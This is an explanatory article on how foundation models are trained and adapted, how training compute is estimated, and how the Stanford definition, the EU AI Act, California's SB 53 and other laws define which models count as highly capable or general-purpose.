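# What counts as a highly capable foundation model

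## How one trained model comes to serve many tasks

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains once on a broad body of data, and that the developer or others then adapt to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished but serves as the common base for many others. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have since put extra duties on companies that develop the most capable of these models. Applying such rules requires a way to tell which models they cover. "Highly capable foundation model" is one name for this group, and knowing how developers build these models and what other companies do with them helps explain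 why the group is hard to define.

### From text to a base model

The model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at what comes next. The calculations pass through layers of simple units, and a number sets the strength of each connection between units. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them. The largest version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, but it uses only about 104 billion of them to process any one piece of text, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

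Text goes into the network as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's models used a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, with one token covering about four characters of English.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer gathers a very large amount of text, hides part of it and has the network predict what is missing. BERT, an early foundation model from Google, learned by guessing a hidden word from the words around it. Most language models since then guess the next token from the ones before. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more likely, and the guesses improve over trillions of tokens. Researchers call this self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the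 cost of labelling had limited earlier methods.

A model trained only to predict the next token can learn many abilities because its training text covers many subjects. To predict the next line of a proof or a computer program well, a network must learn something about mathematics or programming. About half of Llama 3's pretraining text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was code and 8% was multilingual. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, performed passably on many tasks for which OpenAI had never explicitly trained it. Nobody lists a foundation model's abilities beforehand, and people discover many of them only after training, which is awkward for regulators.

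### Post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but may well follow a user's question with more questions, because many web pages list questions that way. Developers turn it into a usable assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

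*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi trained its current flagship model. The team pretrained the model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then ran a "mid-training" stage on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, in passages that grew as long as 512,000 tokens. Next, it used reinforcement learning to train five specialised copies, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged the copies' parameters into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

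Pretraining used most of the computation, but it accounts for less of a model's abilities than it once did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models larger.

### One model, three products

Fitting a trained model to a task is called adaptation. The method that takes the least work is prompting, which means describing the task in ordinary language as part of the input, without changing the model's parameters. GPT-3 made this practical. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which changes its parameters through further training, or write software around it, known as scaffolding, that lets it search a database, run a program or keep notes. A model that uses such tools to work toward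 a goal over many steps is called an agent.

All three products below have used Claude, a family of models from the AI company Anthropic, though not always the same version.

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, built its legal product, CoCounsel Legal, on Anthropic's kit for making agents. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes Claude as supplying "advanced reasoning capability at the foundation layer". Claude's general ability to read, plan and write carries over unchanged. Thomson Reuters adds access to Westlaw and Practical Law documents (1.9 billion by its own count), citations to them, and a record of the steps behind each result.

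The scaffolding in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the model open and edit a software project's files, run commands, see the error messages and try again. Models from the same family handle both lawyers' questions and programmers' bug reports, and most of the difference is in the material and tools they are given.

Intercom, a software company, adapted its customer-service bot Fin first by building software around a model and later by training one further. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a version with 15 to 20 components, in which Claude was the main language model and other parts checked that questions were answerable and applied the client's support policies. Anthropic also mentions adjustable tone and answer length. OpenAI describes a Fin pipeline that uses OpenAI models and involves searching, ranking, writing and checking. By 2026 Fin ran on purpose-built models,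 according to its product page. The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) reports that Intercom made the main one, Apex, by post-training an undisclosed open-weight model on its own data.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model as the trained parameters and the architecture (the design of the network), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

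### Open weights and benchmarks

Intercom could post-train someone else's model because that model had open weights, so anyone could download the parameters, run the model and train it further. With closed weights, the developer keeps the parameters private and other people send inputs to its servers. Meta released the weights of Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model from both before and after post-training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) notes that most open-weight releases leave the training data and methods undisclosed or only partly documented. But the K2 Team also published its data, code and intermediate versions of its model.

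People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions across many academic subjects. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces how quickly such tests become less useful for comparing models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, near the estimated level of human experts. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 91.8%, and the test did little to distinguish strong models. The best coding scores rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026.

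Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is in practice, because some models' training data included the test questions and many tests cover only tidy, narrow tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap".

### Counting training compute

Because scores date so quickly, some laws look instead at training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, and draw a line at a fixed amount. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

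training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives a figure of six operations per parameter for each token processed in training. In the forward pass, the network multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, adding four more. If the developer goes through the same data more than once, the tokens are counted again each time.

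Llama 3's largest model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure.

In a newer design called mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the parameters. The rule should count only these active parameters, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The K2 flagship has 379 billion total parameters, nearly as many as Llama, but only about 23.6 billion are active for any token. With 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, the rule gives about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighteenth of Llama's figure. Using the total parameter count would overstate the result sixteenfold.

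That does not make K2 weaker than Llama 3. Meta compared Llama 3 with GPT-4, a 2023 model. The K2 Team reports that K2 beat GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from July 2026, on one test of tool use.

If a developer discloses neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the days they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reach, which is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP for an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days. Even for its best-documented models, Epoch AI allows for an error of up to a factor of three in either direction. A regulator could make a much more accurate estimate from the developer's records, which competitors and journalists mostly can't see.

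### What a definition has to do

Flaws in a foundation model pass to every product that other companies build on it. That gives lawmakers a reason to put duties on the model's developer as well as on the companies that sell the products. Each law's definition determines which developers have these duties, and a developer whose model falls just outside it has none under that law. Third Way, a US think tank, lists the duties of covered developers. The EU AI Act requires them to publish copyright policies, summaries of their training data and technical documentation, and adds cybersecurity and reporting requirements for models that pose a "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act call for incident reports and for transparency reports that include risk assessments.

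The distinction between model and system matters here too. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because it found that components they had added elicited the obscene output.

The term "highly capable foundation model" describes both what kind of model it is and how capable it is. A foundation model has broad training and can be adapted to many tasks. A chess program that beats every living player is extremely capable, but only at one task, so it isn't a foundation model. The smallest K2 model, which has 0.9 billion parameters and is meant for phones, is a foundation model but is far less capable than the best ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses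 several things a definition could refer to when setting the level of capability, including technical inputs such as compute, measured capabilities, and the setting in which people use the model.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) draws six requirements for a good definition from EU and US law. The table states each requirement as something a good definition achieves.

| Requirement | A good definition... | Legal origin |
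|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | leaves out cases that the rule's purpose gives no reason to regulate | proportionality |
| Not under-inclusive | takes in the cases that the purpose does cover | effectiveness |
| Precise | lets people determine clearly whether a case falls under it | legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine |
| Understandable | keeps to the natural use of words, so that non-experts can in principle apply it | the same |
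| Practicable | takes little effort to apply, with information people typically have | good legislative practice |
| Flexible | survives technical progress | good legislative practice |

Schuett uses the list to argue that laws should not define their scope by the term "AI". Common definitions of AI include harmless game-playing programs. Some also exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because they require a system to achieve its goals. Courts often interpret vague terms, but Schuett argues that "AI" is unusually vague and that leaving its meaning to judges only passes the problem to them. He recommends starting from the risks a law is meant to reduce, then defining its scope by a combination of how developers make a system, what people use it for, and what it can do.

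Schuett rates capabilities as precise, understandable and flexible, but too blunt to use alone, since an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects. The rating for precision rests largely on yes-or-no abilities like this. "Highly capable" is a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose a cut-off and a way to measure it, which brings back much of the vagueness. Schuett found the same problem with human-level general intelligence, doubted that any legal definition of it could be precise enough, and suggested naming narrower abilities that might lead to it, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

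The requirements also conflict. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training begins, so it can work out in advance whether a compute limit applies. A capability test comes closer to what lawmakers worry about, but it can't be run until there is a model to test, and its benchmark may stop being useful within two years. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls covering too many models a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and warns that covering too few leaves potentially dangerous systems outside the rules meant for them.

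## What makes a model a foundation model

Most legal definitions of a foundation model keep some clauses of a 2021 definition and cut others. Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than 100 people at Stanford University, defined a foundation model as "any model that is trained on broad data ...". Under this definition, a model must be trained on broad data and be adaptable to many tasks. Self-supervision at scale is typical but not required.

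### The Stanford definition, clause by clause

The phrase "any model" does not restrict the type of data a model handles. The group's examples were BERT and GPT-3, which handle text, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The definition sets no minimum number of parameters or test score. A model built from another foundation model can also qualify. The group mentions Codex, a programming model that OpenAI built from GPT-3.

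A foundation model must be trained on "broad data", but the group gave no measure of breadth. A model trained only on labelled X-rays of broken wrists clearly fails this condition, and one trained on most of the public web clearly meets it. It is harder to judge models trained on enormous collections of one kind of data, such as protein sequences, the strings of chemical units that make up proteins. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, the Stanford group's reply to its critics, Bommasani and Liang count protein models as foundation models, so data that is broad within one field was apparently enough for them.

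The clause about self-supervision describes common practice, not a requirement. Developers use self-supervision because labelling such broad data would cost too much, and a developer who got the same breadth another way would still have a foundation model. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless lists self-supervision as one of three features that distinguish foundation models from earlier ones. Yet the paper's own examples include ResNet, an image model whose developers trained it on photographs labelled by people. If a law made self-supervision a condition, a developer could argue that its model was exempt because it was trained on labelled data. Much of a current model's training isn't self-supervised, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

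Under the Stanford group's definition, foundation models are generally trained at scale, but they don't have to be, so a small model can be one. The group says transfer learning, which means reusing what a model learned on one task for another, makes foundation models possible, and scale makes them powerful. Scale therefore helps explain why people care about these models.

A model meets the "can be adapted" condition if people could adapt it, whether or not anyone has. The definition gives fine-tuning as an example, but the group also counts prompting, and on that reading almost every use of a chat model is a small act of adaptation. For commercial products, the group had more work in mind, such as restricting what the model can output, filtering abusive text, and checking its answers against documents.

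The Stanford definition gives no number for "a wide range of downstream tasks". *FMplex* (Shastri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes MOMENT, a model for time series (measurements taken one after another, like heart rates or electricity demand), as a foundation model that can classify a series, forecast it and spot odd readings in it. Whether three kinds of task on one kind of data make a wide range is a matter of judgement.

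### Why not "general-purpose model"

The Stanford group considered several other names, including "base model", "platform model", "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". Bommasani and Liang recall several weeks of debate and an "explicit tournament" in which everyone at the group's new research centre could give an opinion.

The group rejected "language model" as too narrow, because the class includes models of images, speech and molecules. "Self-supervised model" described only the training objective, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything interesting happened after pretraining. "Task-agnostic model" described how developers train these models but not what that training means for the products people build afterwards.

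"General-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" came closer, since both convey that one model serves many tasks, but the group objected that neither term captured the models' "unfinished character and the need for adaptation". A pocket knife is general-purpose but finished when it leaves the factory, whereas a foundation is of little use until somebody builds on it.

If a model is only one part of a product, the people who complete the product are partly responsible for whether it does harm. The Stanford group wrote that a model capable of producing toxic text might be tolerable if the companies using it took suitable precautions. It also admitted that the social effects of a specific product are much easier to think through than those of a model that others may adapt for unforeseen purposes.

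Its answer, under the slogan "think ecosystem, act model", was that developers should test a model on a representative set of likely uses and publish the results, much as data sheets are published for metals and plastics. The maker of a steel beam doesn't know which building it will end up in, but can still publish how much load it bears. The analogy is limited because a steelmaker knows in advance which properties to measure, and the developer of a foundation model may not.

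### Emergence and homogenization

That difficulty comes from what the Stanford group calls emergence, where a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone building it in. According to the group, emergence has increased over the past 30 years of AI. From the 1990s, machine learning let programs learn how to do a task from examples, but experts in language or vision still had to choose which features of the data the programs used. Deep learning, which took off around 2010, let networks learn useful features from raw pixels or text, and with foundation models, whole abilities began to emerge as well.

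The group's main example is in-context learning, the ability that makes prompting work. It appeared in GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and OpenAI had not expected it.

Homogenization is the spread of the same methods, and eventually the same models, across many applications. Machine learning let one general algorithm serve many purposes, deep learning let one network design do so, and foundation models let one trained network do so. The group wrote that by 2021 almost all of the best language-processing systems were adapted from a handful of models such as BERT. Google's search engine, which had four billion users, used BERT as one of its signals.

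Companies also have a financial reason to use one model for many tasks. Shastri and colleagues built a server that keeps one copy of a foundation model in memory and attaches small task-specific parts to it. Ten time-series tasks sharing one copy of MOMENT needed 1.17 times the memory of a single task, compared with ten times for separate copies. They tested the approach on 7 models and 92 tasks.

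Emergence and homogenization are each a reason to regulate, but they favour different rules. Homogenization means that thousands of products can inherit one flaw, so rules for it would focus on how many products depend on a model. A mediocre model with many users may then deserve more attention than a brilliant one with few. Emergence means that a model can have abilities its developer never planned, so someone has to test the model itself after training. The Stanford group was most concerned about the combination, in which companies build widely on models whose flaws and abilities nobody has identified.

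Homogenization is also less complete than the 2021 account suggests, because product makers can switch models. Intercom's customer-service bot, for example, has run on models from more than one developer. But switching may not remove every shared flaw. Lu and colleagues review evidence that separately trained models come to represent data in similar ways, though this doesn't prove that they make the same mistakes.

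Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio's *In response to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"* (2021) comments on the Stanford group's plans for education. It warns that outcomes could become homogenized, with pupils in very different schools getting the same style of teaching and the same idea of good writing. One filter that developers used to clean web text disproportionately removed documents in African American English, and a model trained on the remaining text might mark down pupils who write that way. Blodgett and Madaio think teachers could do little about this because the important decisions come before a school sees the model. They predict harm and do not measure it, but they identify people who would have no say under rules that cover only the finished product.

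### The critics of 2021

Most of the early criticism was about the name. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, took "foundation" in its ordinary sense, as something reliable enough to build on. A programmer can write a word processor because the operating system stores and retrieves files with essentially perfect reliability. They argued that GPT-3 had no comparable reliability.

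Marcus and Davis pointed to failures of language models as evidence. When they gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. The linguist Allyson Ettinger had found that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Marcus and Davis concluded that such models can do almost anything well enough for a demonstration but very little reliably. They said a real foundation would need, among other things, a running record of the state of the world, common sense about time, space and cause, and an ability to reason about human values.

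Some of this criticism is out of date. Marcus and Davis also complained that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database, but Thomson Reuters' legal assistant now gives Claude access to one. Developers solved the database problem partly by writing software around the model, which fits the Stanford group's idea of a foundation model as an unfinished component. The complaint about reliability has held up better, since strong test scores still overstate how useful models are in practice.

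Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, was blunter at the Stanford centre's first workshop, where he called the models "castles in the air". In a milder written statement, *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) said that he liked the core idea of training big generic models and fine-tuning them. His own group had done so in 2014, when it trained an image model on a large labelled collection and then fine-tuned it to find objects in pictures. He rejected the suggestion that language models could be the basis for AI research as a whole, though he allowed that this may have been a stronger claim than the Stanford group intended. In his view, intelligence depends on perceiving and acting in a physical world, and models trained on text had no contact with it.

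Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, raised a different concern about the name. She told Tech Brew, for *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), that Stanford had given a new name to something that already had one. Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. Whittaker said that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" because it assumed that any future in AI would inevitably involve these models.

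In their reply, Bommasani and Liang agreed that existing models were "shaky foundations in significant ways" and that the new name might obscure earlier criticism. They answered Whittaker by arguing that the name makes the old criticisms more serious, since a biased model does more damage when many products are built on it. They also denied having claimed that these models are the foundation of AI. They had avoided the word "foundational" because it implies fundamental principles, whereas a foundation can be shaky. They pointed out to Malik that foundation models need not learn from text alone. CLIP had learned from pictures with captions, and a model called MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcribed speech.

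The reply defends the definition better than the name. The 2021 definition doesn't require a model to be reliable, so GPT-3's blunders are no reason to doubt that it was a foundation model. But people hear the name far more often than the definition, and Ernest Davis fairly described how it sounds when he complained to Tech Monitor that the word suggests "a lot more than their delivery". The dispute matters little for lawmakers, because an unreliable model used in thousands of products is, if anything, a stronger case for regulation than a reliable one.

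### Defined by role or by ability

The definition leaves open a harder question: whether a foundation model is something people build on or something with general abilities. Bommasani and Liang lean towards the role, writing that the name emphasises the function these models "(are intended to) serve". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) starts from ability. It describes foundation models as models like GPT-4 that "demonstrate a base of general capabilities", which let people adapt them. It treats "general-purpose AI model" as another name for the same thing, although the Stanford group had rejected that term. Four cases show where the two approaches differ.

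BERT is the clearest foundation model by role, because so many researchers and companies built on it, but its abilities make it a doubtful case. It fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation. Its value lay in what it had learned about language, which others made usable through fine-tuning. If "general capabilities" includes usefulness that appears only after fine-tuning, BERT qualifies, but Seger and colleagues refer to capabilities that a model demonstrates, and give examples such as conversation and image analysis.

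The verdicts reverse for a chat model that someone uses without adapting it. It clearly passes the ability test, since the same model can give someone a recipe and then help with a tax form. It fits the role test less well, because the user isn't building anything. The Stanford group could answer that a prompt is a kind of adaptation, or that companies also build on the same model, as Thomson Reuters does with Claude. Both answers are sound, but the first weakens the idea that a foundation model is incomplete. Bommasani and Liang wrote in 2021 that a foundation needs "(possibly substantial) subsequent building to be useful". Developers now do much of that building through post-training, before release, which weakens the group's main reason for preferring "foundation" to "general-purpose".

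Models for a single field are the most contested case. The entry *Foundation model* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists foundation models for astronomy, radiology, genomics and chemistry, among other fields, and Shastri and colleagues add energy, finance and health. These models fit the term in their role as a base for many uses. Biologists can adapt one protein model to many separate questions, and a weather model trained on decades of global measurements could serve people who forecast storms, waves or air pollution. But their abilities aren't general if that means working across subjects, since a protein model can't draft a letter. Researchers who call these foundation models mean that each is a shared base within its field. Lawmakers who use the term usually mean something like GPT-4, which causes confusion when one group reads the other's documents.

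The last case is a broad model that nobody builds on, perhaps because its developer keeps it in-house. It has the same general abilities as a released model. Under a definition based on role, it is not a foundation model, or is one only if its developer intends others to use it. A law that relied on actual use would miss it. This would be a serious gap because a developer's own staff can misuse a model or lose control of it. The Stanford definition avoids this gap by covering any broad model that people can adapt, whether or not anyone has.

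The phrase "can be adapted" in the Stanford definition is a compromise between defining foundation models by their role and defining them by their abilities. It covers BERT and chat models, as well as models that their developers haven't released. It probably also covers protein models, if tasks within one field count as a wide enough range. A test based on role would suit rules about flaws that products inherit from a model, and a test based on abilities would suit rules about dangerous uses. Legislators who want one definition for both purposes have a reason to keep the Stanford wording.

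*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) proposes separate rules for training a model and for using it, without defining foundation models. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, would have the training rules cover issues such as copyright and personal data, while the rules for use would depend on the task, such as driving a car or deciding who gets a loan. This avoids the borderline cases above, but it would put most duties on the companies that deploy a model, which often can't fix flaws in the model they were given. Park also wants government institutes to test the models.

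### How the wording reached the law

Lawmakers mostly kept the definition and edited it. The table sets the main versions side by side.

| | Data | Training method | Design | Use | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (2021) | broad data | generally self-supervision at scale | none | can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks | none |
| UK competition authority (2023) | vast amounts of data | none | none | can be adapted to a wide range of tasks and operations | none |
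| European Parliament (June 2023) | broad data at scale | none | for generality of output | can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks | none |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | broad data | generally self-supervision | none | applicable across a wide range of contexts | at least tens of billions of parameters; strong performance at dangerous tasks |
| California SB 53 (2025) | a broad data set | none | for generality of output | adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | none |

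The UK's Competition and Markets Authority wanted to know whether a few companies would come to control the market, so its definition described an industry and did not set legal duties. As Kris Yotam's wiki records it, the definition replaced the requirement for broad data with one for "vast amounts of data." This is looser than the original, because a company could train a speech transcriber on a vast amount of audio and still have a tool for one job. Only the clause about a wide range of tasks then excludes such models.

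The European Parliament took up the term while amending the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Members adopted the amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament's official record of the file. Their definition dropped self-supervision, kept "at scale" but applied it to the data, and changed "downstream" to "distinctive". It also required the model to be "designed for generality of output", in the wording reproduced by the legal publisher Chambers. A summary by the law firm Sidley, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, quotes the definition as beginning "an AI system model", which combines two things that later rules treat separately, AI systems and AI models.

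The final Act replaced the Parliament's term with "general-purpose AI models" and mentions self-supervision only as one way such models may be trained. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order used a definition closer to Stanford's, which also said that these models "generally" use self-supervision. But the order covered a narrower category, the "dual-use foundation model", so it added a minimum size and a criterion for performance on dangerous tasks.

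California's SB 53 is the version now in force that keeps the plain term. Section 22757.11(f), in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a foundation model to meet three conditions:

1. Its developer trained it on "a broad data set".
2. It is "designed for generality of output".
3. It is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

*Lineage Entries*, by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, traces California's definition to the Stanford definition with the technical details removed, and suggests that debates over the EU Act probably supplied the idea of generality. California seems to have taken the last two conditions from the European Parliament's 2023 text, a draft the EU had already dropped. They match it almost word for word, including the odd choice of "distinctive", where the final EU Act has "distinct".

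A model must meet all of the conditions. The Stanford sentence also required both breadth and adaptability, but the design condition is new and changes which models qualify. OpenAI did not design GPT-3's most striking ability, and a model that turned out to be general by accident would arguably fail the test. In practice, few companies could claim that their model's generality was an accident. The design condition is also useful because SB 53 applies to developers who have only begun to train a model. Nobody can test what the model does at that point, but the developer knows what it is trying to make.

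"Generality of output" is more troublesome. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption, and BERT produces guesses at missing words or strings of numbers that other software interprets. Shastri and colleagues describe a group of foundation models, including MOMENT, whose outputs have a fixed shape. On a natural reading, such models don't have general output, however many uses people find for them. CLIP and BERT, two of the Stanford group's three original examples, might therefore fall outside California's definition, which is a far better fit for models that write text or generate pictures. Lenhart and colleagues call the key phrases "under-defined" and expect disputes over them.

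These disputes matter because the statute's main duties depend on the term. They apply to developers of a "frontier model", which is a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A protein-design model that isn't a foundation model can't be a frontier model, no matter how much computing power went into it. Lenhart and colleagues note that the law leaves out narrower models that pose foreseeable harm. The definition of catastrophic risk also uses the term "foundation model". Information from a frontier model doesn't count towards that risk if people could get it in much the same form from a public source "other than a foundation model". This exclusion applies if a textbook contains the information, but not if the only other public source is another chatbot.

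The California legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the legal definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement doesn't cover the definition of "foundation model", even though the legislature also found that foundation models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

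## How wide a range of tasks makes a model general-purpose

Under California's SB 53, the test is whether a developer designed its model for generality, whereas under the final EU AI Act the model must in fact be general. The Act's duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(63) defines mainly by the range of tasks they can do well. The article doesn't specify how many tasks or which ones.

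### Article 3(63), condition by condition

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but it left this definition alone. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the additions and deletions marked, has the same wording as the 2024 text. A general-purpose AI model must meet four conditions:

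1. It is "an AI model".
2. It "displays significant generality".
3. It is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".
4. It "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications".

Sun and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define "AI model". It states only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

The conditions about generality and tasks largely determine which models count as general-purpose, and they overlap. Recital 97 of the Act lists both as "key functional characteristics" of these models, without explaining how a model could have one and lack the other. The word "competently" excludes systems that can attempt many tasks but do them badly. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, give the example of a simple autocomplete program,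 which could in theory finish a complex report but would do it poorly.

The condition about integration rarely matters, since almost any model with broad abilities can go into many products. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a possible exception in which a company uses cryptographic checks to lock a very able model to one robot, so that nobody can build it into anything else. The model would be general enough but would still arguably fall outside the definition.

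The article also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A broad model that a developer uses only for internal research is therefore not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, although it is a foundation model under the Stanford definition. The exclusion ends when the developer puts the model on the market, whether customers download it or use it through the developer's servers.

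The article's definition covers AI models "including where" the developer used a large amount of data and self-supervision at scale. "Including where" introduces an example rather than a requirement, and recital 97 also mentions reinforcement learning as a typical training method. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) nevertheless lists large data and self-supervision as two of the conditions a model must meet.

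Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. They help courts interpret the articles but are not binding by themselves. The only number is in Recital 98, which treats a model as general and competent if it has "at least a billion of parameters" and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks.

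### From intended use to ability

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no category for such models. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so a program for screening job applicants faced stricter rules than a spam filter. Lenhart and colleagues recount that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, EU policymakers had to fit a tool with many shifting purposes into a law that assumed each tool had a single purpose.

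In its draft of December 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, defined a "general purpose AI system" as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, speech recognition or translation. A provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. A narrow tool can perform any one of the listed functions. Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, report that the draft was heavily criticised because a simple speech recogniser would qualify. Uuk and colleagues thought it might even cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said the draft covered their systems and 13% weren't sure.

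*Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, a news report on the dispute, reports two suggestions that resemble later versions of the Act. Alexandra Belias of DeepMind recommended adding criteria such as the range of tasks a model can perform. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI research lab, preferred a term that AI researchers already used, such as "foundation models". The European Parliament's text of June 2023 used "foundation model" for models "designed for generality of output". After negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, the final Act dropped "foundation model" and made the range of tasks the core of the definition.

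The final Act separately defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is built on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes.

Between 2022 and 2024, the test for a general-purpose model changed from what the provider intended, to what the developer designed, to what the model can do. A provider has much less control over how people use a general model than over its own stated intentions. Uuk and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3. Its makers had customised the model for a single purpose, but players could still use GPT-3's other abilities by writing the right prompts. A test based on ability would classify the model correctly, whatever the game's makers advertised.

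The drawback is that ability is harder to check than intention. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* warned that the final wording could still cover a wide variety of technologies, and predicted objections and possibly court cases.

### The Commission's shortcut

The European Commission enforces these rules, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine providers who break them. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it decides which models count as general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

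The Commission declined to list the tasks a model must perform. It considered a precise list unfeasible because these models have so many abilities and uses. It also wanted a check simple enough for the many companies that have to work out whether the rules apply to them. It settled on an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

- the developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train the model, and
- the model can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

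Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so a single compute threshold can stand in for both quantities in recital 98, which doesn't say how much data is "a large amount". The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and may use benchmarks in future.

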